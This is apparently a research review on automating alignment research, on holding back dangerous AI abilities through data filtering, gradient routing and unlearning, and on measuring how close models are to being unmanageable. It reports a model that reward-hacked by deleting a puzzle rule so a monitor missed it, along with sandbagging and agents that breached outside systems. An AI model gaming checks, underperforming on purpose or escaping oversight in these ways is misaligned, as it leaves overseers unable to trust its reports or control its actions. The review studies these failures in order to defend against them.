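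The experiment also shows how a judge's blind spots can pass into the model it trains. The experts found the trained model's plans sounder, but judged them the more feasible of the two only 36% of the time. The grading copy was poor at noticing unnecessary cost and effort, so training did little to discourage either. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger AI grader's scores no longer kept pace. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. A company training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger AI grader to check against, and would need human experts instead.

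A model can also earn rewards of this kind without planning well. If the goal and the requirements come from the same part of a paper, the goal can leak some of the requirements, and a model can meet those by restating it. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took the goal from each paper's aims and background, and the requirements from its methods and experiments. This cut leakage to 3.7%, compared with 12–34% in existing datasets. Models trained on PaperGym's dataset won 58% of three-way comparisons, compared with 28% for models trained on a rival dataset.

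Choosing what to work on is harder to score than planning how to do it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the score. They showed a model the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and rewarded it for picking the one with more citations. Training only on computer science papers raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics papers and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics papers. A version trained on all fields also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two papers conference reviewers had rated higher.

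These figures may overstate the improvement in taste. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. Training may have raised some scores by making the model more consistent, without making it a better judge of research.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge trained on citations to reward another model for proposing research ideas. A panel of three leading AI systems preferred the rewarded model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73% when an untrained judge provided the reward, so learning from citations accounted for only a small part of the gain. Nobody carried out these ideas or the plans in Goel and colleagues' study. Citations also favour popular topics, and an alignment idea that matters mainly for future systems may attract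 few.

The experiments didn't test whether such training makes models better at alignment research. Researchers could test this by giving a trained model the kind of open-ended question Claude failed on and having experts grade the finished research without knowing which model produced it.

### Forecasting and calibration

Forecasting requires judgement, but forecasts can still be given a definite score because the outcomes eventually become known. Greenblatt thinks practice at forecasting might partly carry over to other work that requires good epistemics.

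A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't teach it calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a wrong answer then gets the same reward whether the model was confident or cautious, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore rewarded both accuracy and honest confidence. Their model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. The confidence part of the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

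2*pq* − *q*²

which is highest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

AI systems generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a certain date. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these questions matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on real outcomes beat one with 235 billion parameters on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models in a narrower skill, sampling from mathematical distributions, and their random choices in ordinary language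 also followed the intended frequencies more closely.

These results are encouraging, but news questions have short answers that can soon be checked against events. Strategic questions about AI often can't be checked this way, because they are about what would happen if a company did something that it then decides not to do.

Training a system on forecasting also makes forecasting a less useful test of whether the system is really trying. Greenblatt imagines giving a huge budget to a system that has never trained on forecasting and asking it for the best predictions it can make. If the system were really trying, it might train a copy of itself to forecast and work out how far to trust the results. If developers had already trained it to forecast, good predictions would be much weaker evidence that it was trying. Developers could partly avoid this by training on some tasks of this type and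 testing on others.

### Wisdom and philosophy

Alignment researchers also face questions that no event will settle, such as what counts as manipulation when a system is far more persuasive than any person. Developers could include difficult, high-stakes philosophical questions in training so that systems don't encounter them for the first time when the answer matters, though this might make the systems harder to control. They could also train systems to recognise questions where evidence is scarce and people rely on intuition, and to refer them to people.

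Philosophy has no answer key, so a model rewarded for arguments that people find convincing may learn their mistakes. Greenblatt suggests looking for this by varying the quality of supervision. Developers could train copies of a model under weak, moderate and careful supervision, and have the most careful judges assess them all. If the copies do about equally well, their performance depends little on their supervisors' errors. If performance drops sharply under weaker supervision, even a model trained under the best supervision available may be learning errors that better judges would catch.

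Greenblatt thinks a system would be good enough if it had judgement like that of any of several thoughtful researchers, such as Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about a great deal. He thinks this despite the wide disagreement among experts on AI risk, which might suggest that nobody knows what good judgement in the field looks like. He allows that worse judgement within this range might make the work five times slower. Developers could also combine several styles of reasoning, and simulate what each would have predicted in past cases. Testing styles against past cases is hard with people, because few people with a given style have made enough predictions to judge it by.

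### Extreme skills and better elicitation

Developers could also make a system extremely strong at one narrow skill. An alignment programme based on formal proofs, for example, might use a system that proves theorems far better than any person. Greenblatt thinks this could speed up the work considerably, with less added risk than a general increase in ability. But if proofs take up half of a project's time, even instant proofs can only double its pace. Somebody still has to work out which theorem would show that a real system is safe.

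Models may already have some of the missing ability and need only better elicitation. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training brought out planning ability that the model already had. When they trained a smaller model to imitate example plans, the share of requirements its plans met fell from 12% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 30%. An AI system had written the example plans, which were often vague, so the drop doesn't show that imitating good human work would fail.

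Greenblatt is wary of improving elicitation in general. If a company gets its systems to use their abilities more fully in every kind of work, they will also do more capabilities research, which will speed up AI progress. He thinks a general improvement could be worth making late in a period of fast progress, if nothing else would remove the bottleneck.

### Tasks on which people can check conceptual work

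Developers can't tell whether any of these methods works unless they can measure how well models do conceptual research. They could ask a model to reproduce or improve on research that people have finished but not published, which it can't have learned from its training data. Greenblatt mentions such work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations concerned with risks from AI. Developers could also train a model only on material from before another field took shape, and see whether it develops the field in a sensible direction.

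These tests can become less reliable over time, because there is little suitable material and developers may keep adjusting their methods until the scores rise. Greenblatt worries about this less for abilities than for alignment, since abilities are easier to test and overshooting the target usually does less harm. Scoring answers by their similarity to a human answer also penalises a system for finding a better one.

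Long projects are even harder to check. A system running at fifty times human speed does about four years of one person's work in a month. If the work is conceptual, people may need many months or even years to check it. Greenblatt considers this the main difficulty. He hopes developers can measure how performance changes with the length of tasks and the quality of supervision, and then extrapolate to work they can't check.

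### Adapting alignment research to AI systems

Besides changing the systems, people can make alignment research easier to automate. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner is most enthusiastic about researchers and engineers building tools to automate safety research now, because the attempt will show where the problems lie. He also proposes clearer feedback, the factor that most influences his forecast. Researchers could build deliberately misaligned models to test their methods on, or simulated settings in which one team attacks and another defends. The benchmarks for Anthropic's ten alignment failures are an example of what clearer feedback makes possible. But on Wehner's scale, closing the whole gap through feedback alone would require raising safety research's feedback score from 3.4 to 7.7 out of 10, slightly above that of capabilities research now.

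He also wants people to write detailed research proposals, so that they supply the insight and AI systems do the engineering. A benchmark of safety research tasks would show how much the systems can do. Researchers could publish failed experiments and transcripts of their brainstorming for AI systems to learn from, though Wehner gives the supply of such data little weight in his forecast.

People outside AI companies can do most of this on their own. Companies would have to agree to two of his other suggestions, reserving a share of computing power for automated safety research and giving safety researchers early access to new models. For example, a company might use each new model only for safety research for its first month. If it replaced its best model every ten weeks, safety researchers would have the best one to themselves about two-fifths of the time. This would slow the company's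 capabilities research, putting it at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same.

Alignment researchers could also work closely with engineers who build AI tools for them. An assistant that takes a request and returns a finished answer is a poor fit when the researcher is still working out the question. A better tool might ask questions, help turn an informal argument into axioms that a proof checker can test, and show how correcting one passage would change its other answers. This collaboration would work best with researchers who have their own approach to alignment, because those who plan only to automate alignment research have no research of their own on which to test the tool.

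### Would capabilities researchers benefit as much?

Most of these improvements would also help people trying to make AI systems stronger. A tool that helps develop a half-formed argument is useful in almost any field. In one example from Tong and colleagues' study, the trained model proposes a new method of reinforcement learning for language models, which is capabilities research. Training on specific tasks can also raise general ability. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained a small model on 400 kinds of automatically checked problems, and its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points. If skills carry over from other fields to alignment research, some of them should carry over to capabilities research too.

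Wehner acknowledges this risk, but expects tools for automating safety research to help safety research much more. Some of his proposals would mainly help safety research. Giving safety researchers a month of early access doesn't help capabilities researchers until the month ends, and a benchmark for detecting hidden goals is of limited use to them. Better research taste would help capabilities researchers immediately, but it might still help alignment research more, because capabilities researchers can more often do without it by trying many ideas and keeping whichever raises a score.

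Researchers could test whether targeted training brings alignment abilities forward by training one copy of a model on conceptual alignment tasks and another on general research tasks, with equal computing power. They would test both on open-ended alignment questions, capabilities research and cyberattacks. If the first copy improves more at alignment research, relative to its other gains, than the second does, such training can help developers build systems that are useful for alignment research while still safe. If both copies improve in the same proportions, the training only produces the same mix of abilities sooner.

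## Can developers hold back the abilities that make AI dangerous?

Developers can also extend the period when AI systems are both safe and useful by delaying the abilities that make systems unmanageable. This works only if it delays unmanageable systems by more than it delays useful ones. Leaving subjects out of training can make training less efficient, and alignment research may need some of those subjects.

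The loss of ability also has to last through further training. Developers keep training a model after the first stage, customers or thieves may train it further, and an escaped model might be able to train itself. Researchers test whether the ability returns by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here about the missing subject.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

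In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on dangerous biology. The strict filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. For part of the training data, a milder filter sent these documents to a small language model, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

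To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues started from a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

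O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so a lack of computing power wouldn't stop anyone. Attackers might still be stopped by a lack of good training material, because the documents and questions used in the experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble.

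Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Another safeguard prevented this, but fine-tuning and supplied text together defeated every defence in the study. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right paper gets limited extra help from a model that reads it. This makes misuse by people somewhat less worrying, but a rogue system could do the searching itself.

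*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered training data for harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A medium-sized model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of useful abilities. Because guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, but it did show that choosing what to remove is hard. The classifier that best recognised invented examples of harmful text didn't help when added as a second filtering stage on real training data, and the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly.

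A harmless document can contain one dangerous passage, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, its closest neighbour. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the filtering slightly lowered its biology score.

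These factors can be converted into delays. If the effective computing power behind leading models grew tenfold a year, a leading model with token filtering would be about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered one from nearly four years earlier. With document filtering, the delay would be about a year and a half. Both factors grew with model size in the experiments, but even the largest model tested was far smaller than those companies now deploy. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences. Without viral proteins in their training data, models of up to 3 billion parameters were worse at viral proteins but not at others, and restoring the ability was harder in larger models.

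It is unclear how much filtering companies do. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it released. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

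A filter has to catch nearly all the dangerous text, and the resulting model lacks the knowledge even when a trusted user needs it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting a model learn everything while controlling where in the network it stores each subject. Ordinary training adjusts all the model's weights after each batch of text to reduce its errors. Gradient routing lets chosen text adjust only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

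This method tolerates some labelling mistakes. Once part of the network begins to specialise in a subject, it also tends to take in related material that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal state, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

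*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish later, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, though none of the models tested was large.

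Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. This weakened the model's other knowledge as much as training it with about 5% less computing power would have. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same number as for a model trained with a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

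Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. One training run can produce 16 versions, one for each combination of modules. Filtering the training text instead would require a separate run for each version. The modular models closely matched filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training text had no labels, the modular model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because filtering let through all the unlabelled dangerous text.

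A company could use such modules to switch off virology in the copies that do alignment research, since those copies rarely need it, and leave it on for vaccine researchers. Switching off the cybersecurity module might be less effective. Its training text came from research papers, while the main part of the network was trained on ordinary code, so a model without the module could lack the literature on attacks and still program well enough to find vulnerabilities. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, but did not measure whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later stages of training, in which companies teach models to work as agents.

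### Removing knowledge after training

Removing knowledge from a finished model would be more convenient. *Unlearning* methods train a model to fail on a chosen subject while behaving as before on everything else. RMU, a leading method, does this by scrambling the model's internal processing of the subject.

Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, are usually easy to reverse. When Shilov and colleagues used one such method, RMU, to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, 50 steps of fine-tuning restored it, compared with 350 steps after their own method. In their largest models, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after token filtering as after RMU, and the gap grew with model size. Roland and colleagues mostly reversed the effects of another unlearning method by fine-tuning on 512 passages.

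One test suggests that unlearned knowledge stays in a model's weights. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the rest. If the model can now give answers that the retraining didn't contain, they must still have been in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger. According to *KUDA* (2026), unlearned knowledge can also return after fine-tuning on harmless text or when the weights are stored at lower precision. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that unlearning is about as fragile as ordinary safety training because both mainly hide knowledge.

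Newer methods do somewhat better, and unlearning can still be a low-effort extra safeguard for a model that stays on its developer's servers. But the developer could accidentally undo it with later training, so they would need to check after each round whether the removed knowledge has returned.

### Why general abilities are harder to remove

All these experiments remove subject areas, such as medicine or Spanish. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this works because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work out what they contain. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which are tendencies that don't require precise knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate.

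General abilities such as planning are probably even harder to filter out. Recipes, proofs, computer programs and histories all contain plans, so a developer can't keep a model from learning to plan by removing a small set of documents. Later training on almost any long task also improves planning. The large general factor in benchmark scores is consistent with this, though it could have other causes. Even if a developer could remove planning, the resulting system couldn't run a research project.

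| Ability | Where a model gets it | Can developers hold it back? | Does alignment research need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons biology | A small share of documents | Largely, if they act before or during the first stage of training | Rarely |
| Knowledge of how AI might evade oversight | Writing about AI safety | Perhaps | Often |
| Programming | Code and practice on coding tasks | Only at great cost | Yes |
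| Planning over long tasks | Nearly all of training | No established method | Yes, for long projects |
| Reasoning that leaves no readable trace | The network's design and its training | Partly | No, though it might make research faster |

The best methods therefore address a danger that may not be the most urgent. In the earlier example, dangerous cyber ability arrived in year 4 and dangerous biological ability in year 8. Filtering out biology could delay the biological danger by a decade, but systems would still become unmanageable in year 4. Cyber ability has also advanced furthest in reality, and much of it depends on programming. Removing biology would lengthen the time in the region only once defences against cyberattacks were good enough that biological ability would be the first to make systems unmanageable.

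A system with strong general ability can also fill many of the gaps in its knowledge by searching, reading and reasoning. The hardest gaps to fill are results that only experiments can provide, especially if they are unpublished.

Some knowledge about AI itself might make systems harder to manage. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could scheme, deceive people or sabotage research. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on a related plan to remove discussion of AI safety, including control and evaluation methods, and see how a model's behaviour changes. A model that doesn't know how its monitors work may be worse at evading them, but it would also be poor at monitoring research.

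Developers may be able to get around this by supplying information with each task. Filtered models can still use text that someone gives them. This is a weakness if the text is dangerous, but it also lets researchers give a model the papers it needs for one project and withhold them from its other copies. The developer would have to watch the copies that receive risky material more closely.

### Removing a habit

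When an ability has to stay, developers can still try to change how a model uses it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. In their main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and return both a solution and a program to test it. The model got full reward whenever its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that any solution would pass or, more subtly, by deleting the rule that each number can appear only once.

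A monitor caught the model cheating only when it replaced tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised the attempts the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing tests and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The monitor missed these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the cheating had ended.

Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which part of the network would learn from each attempt. Attempts that the monitor flagged could change only a removable set of extra neurons. During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed those neurons, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The subtler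 cheats never developed, perhaps partly because the easiest one kept earning full reward. If the monitor had missed that cheat, the method might have done much worse.

The same approach might make a capable research agent easier to manage without making it a worse researcher. But a number puzzle is very different from a research project, and a system that no longer tends to cheat may still be able to. Further training that rewards cheating could also restore the tendency, so developers would need to repeat the test after each later stage of training.

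### Keeping reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. A developer could instead choose a design that passes internal numbers from one step to the next. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas 4,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each could carry up to 64,000 bits. A model built this way might reason better or faster, but people couldn't read its reasoning directly. A company that keeps to text gives up that possible gain, and it would lose more by doing so if a competitor made the other design work.

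Of the general properties that make AI dangerous, unreadable reasoning may be the easiest to avoid, since alignment research needs good reasoning but doesn't need it to be hidden. Having a model reason in readable text leaves its abilities in place and raises the level of ability at which it can still be managed, because safeguards can check the reasoning. This only works if the text reflects fairly well what the model is doing, and models can do some reasoning without writing it down.

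Developers can also ruin readable reasoning by training on it. If they penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it, much as the penalised model in the puzzle experiment moved to cheats that the monitor missed. Developers can avoid this by using a monitor's findings to investigate and restrict a model, but not to reward or penalise it in training. This takes discipline, because penalising bad reasoning immediately makes the text look better.

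### Systems that answer but don't act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their own uncertainty. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world, so it should have no reason to escape or seek power, however much it knew. In the earlier two-axis example, it would be like the system with *R* = 70 and *D* = 30, which is possible but away from the usual path.

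One objection is that research requires action, and a system that only answers questions could propose experiments but not run them. Claude's agents found their best fixes for alignment failures by trying about 150 methods on each failure and learning from the results. If a person spent ten minutes checking and starting each experiment, 150 experiments would take 25 hours. That may be reasonable for one project, but a thousand such projects a week would occupy more than 600 people full-time. The design is therefore better suited to research with few, carefully chosen experiments, and to hard conceptual questions where people mainly want a good answer, than to mass trial and error.

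A developer could remove the delay with a program that asks the model which experiment to run next, runs it, reports the result and asks again. The program and model together would be an agent, even if the model had no goals. The agent's safety would depend on what the program can ask and do. A program that can only train small models on a sealed computer is much less dangerous than one that can send messages and buy computing power. People could also misuse the model's answers directly, for example by asking how to make a weapon.

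Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. This avoids the objection about research, because the agents do the acting. But the guardrail must understand actions proposed by very capable agents, so it would have to improve as they do. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it leaves open whether such a system could keep up with leading agents.

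### Restricting some training runs

A company that makes any of these choices may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests an international project with a monopoly on certain training runs, in a note it describes as closer to work in progress than a finished proposal. The monopoly would cover only runs that exceed a threshold of computing power and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other large runs could continue outside the project. Earlier proposals would have brought all frontier development into such a project, including work on systems that help people manage the risks.

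The note treats the ability to automate AI research as the most worrying one, because it could very quickly turn systems that are easy to control into superintelligence. Holding it back would keep progress from speeding up and shortening the stage in which systems are useful for alignment research and still manageable.

Governments would also pay for helpful abilities through grants, prizes and promises to buy systems that meet a standard. The note's examples, which it calls "artificial wisdom", include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Some of these overlap with the judgement that Greenblatt fears will lag, so this part of the plan could speed up useful systems as well as hold back dangerous ones.

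Forethought expects enforcement to be feasible because few organisations can afford training runs of this size. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. In one version, a trusted company would get permission for a large run if it agreed to oversight and promised not to meaningfully advance the automation of AI research. In a looser version, companies would need no permission, but producing a large model that did so would be illegal.

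A reader of the note doubted that anyone could clearly define AI that can do AI research on its own. The note's answer is that laws against fraud work without a precise list of everything they forbid. But fraud is rarely a side effect of honest business, whereas a company that trains a better coding agent for ordinary customers will usually make it better at AI research too. An inspector who looked only at the company's aims would allow that training, while one who looked at the resulting ability might have to stop most work on coding agents.

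Another concern in the note is that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model until it had a prohibited ability. The filtering experiments give some hope of preventing this for specific knowledge, but a model that is strong at programming may need little extra training to do machine-learning engineering.

The restriction hinders alignment research more directly, because most alignment research is machine-learning research, and a system that could automate it would probably fall under the monopoly. Companies outside the project could use permitted systems for forecasting, strategy and perhaps some conceptual work, while people continued to do much of the engineering. The international project itself would have to build the automated alignment researcher and decide how much of that system's time to spend on making its successors safe.

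## Would developers know they were in the region, and would they stay there?

Developers who can build a system that is strong at research and weak at dangerous skills must still recognise that they have it, and then resist moving on to something riskier. They judge whether a system is in this region by testing it, but many of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models.

### Tests that models outgrow

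Early in 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests weren't on track to do what if-then commitments require of them. It wanted tests that could show either that a model was seriously dangerous or that it wasn't. A model that fails simple hacking exercises probably isn't a hacking threat, but one that passes may still be unable to carry out a serious attack, because the exercises cover only some of what an attack requires. So as models improve, developers lose evidence of safety before they have proof of danger. OpenAI was in this position in August. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra *may* have a Critical level of cyber ability, and it required its strictest security on that basis.

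METR's time-horizon tasks have become too short to measure the best models. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours". Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours, although the longest task in the test takes a person 30 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* extrapolated from a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and reached 87 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, these two estimates are more than four months of progress apart.

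The spread was far wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR gave three incompatible time horizons for the model, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and did not consider any of them robust. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. If systems became unmanageable at a horizon of 50 hours, Sol would be well below the limit by the first estimate and above it by the other two.

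Results also depend on the software around a model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software and 99.9% with another, which is about a 600-fold increase in the odds of success. The odds on that test had been roughly tripling each month, so changing the software had about the same effect as six months of progress.

Which score is right depends on the purpose. The lower score provides the common setup needed to compare models over time. To locate the manageability limit, a developer needs the best result anyone could get from the model, because a thief or an escaped system can choose its own software. To locate the usefulness threshold, the developer needs the result its own alignment researchers can get. A company that is poor at elicitation may therefore think its system has barely entered the region when more skilled users could already get results that put it past the manageability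 limit.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, Greenblatt suggests checking how an ability changes with scale. If the ability rises steadily across weaker models but levels off or falls in the strongest, that model may be holding back. The check works only if people trust that the weaker models tried.

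### The cost of an error

Measurement error takes up a larger part of a narrow region than of a wide one. Suppose a company wants at most a 5% chance that its system is over the manageability limit. If its errors in measuring dangerous ability follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, it has to stop 1.64*σ* short of the limit. With the width of the region *W* and the error *σ* both in months of progress, the time that the company can safely use is

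*W* − 1.64*σ*

| Width of the region | Usable time, error of 2 months | Usable time, error of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20.7 months | 17.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 6 months | 2.7 months | none |

An error of four months is small compared with the spread in METR's figures for Sol. A company that leaves a margin for it loses about a quarter of a two-year region and all of a six-month one. Better measurement can therefore let a company use a region it would otherwise have to skip. A company that leaves no margin can use the whole region, but when its measurements put it at the limit, there is an even chance that it is already past the limit.

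### Finding out late

Developers may recognise the usefulness threshold only after passing it. Experts can take months to judge whether a conceptual idea is good, and even the effect of AI on ordinary programming is hard to measure. METR (2026) reported that some programmers in its productivity experiments left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the experiments underestimate its benefit.

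Estimates based on the amount of code have a different weakness, because padding inflates them. In one of Kwa's calculations, a researcher who spent half of the working day coding before AI, and now produces *M* times as much code, has become √*M* times as productive. Eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. If half of that code is padding, useful output has risen only fourfold, and the researcher is only twice as productive.

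The clearest case of late recognition is the acceleration at Anthropic, which began about a year before the public learned of it. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Epoch AI's index had shown no clear change of pace by September, but it covers many companies and relies on models that outsiders can test.

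METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark figure is 1.9 times the old rate, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

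Anthropic had been close to a twofold speed-up for some time. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. These estimates cover AI research as a whole. Companies have fewer measures of alignment research, so they could cross a threshold there with even less warning.

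A company also loses time at the start of the region if it is slow to recognise that its systems have become useful. If recognition takes three months and the company's error in measuring danger is four months, it can make deliberate use of only about two and a half months of a twelve-month region.

### The pauses of 2026

Rogero is pessimistic about the whole plan partly because he predicts that leading companies would go straight past the region in pursuit of greater ability. A policy change Anthropic made in February gives his prediction some support. The company had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped such unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Nathan Calvin includes this change in a list of criticisms of the company, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic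 Versus Anthropic*. In June, Anthropic asked instead for the option of a verifiable global pause, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year. OpenAI did so after its agents breached Hugging Face, and again after an agent got limited internet access in September.

| Company and period | What stopped | For how long | Main use of the time |
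|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August | Security and monitoring, with some alignment work |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Security and alignment improvements |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security |
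| OpenAI, from late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Security and monitoring, with some alignment work |

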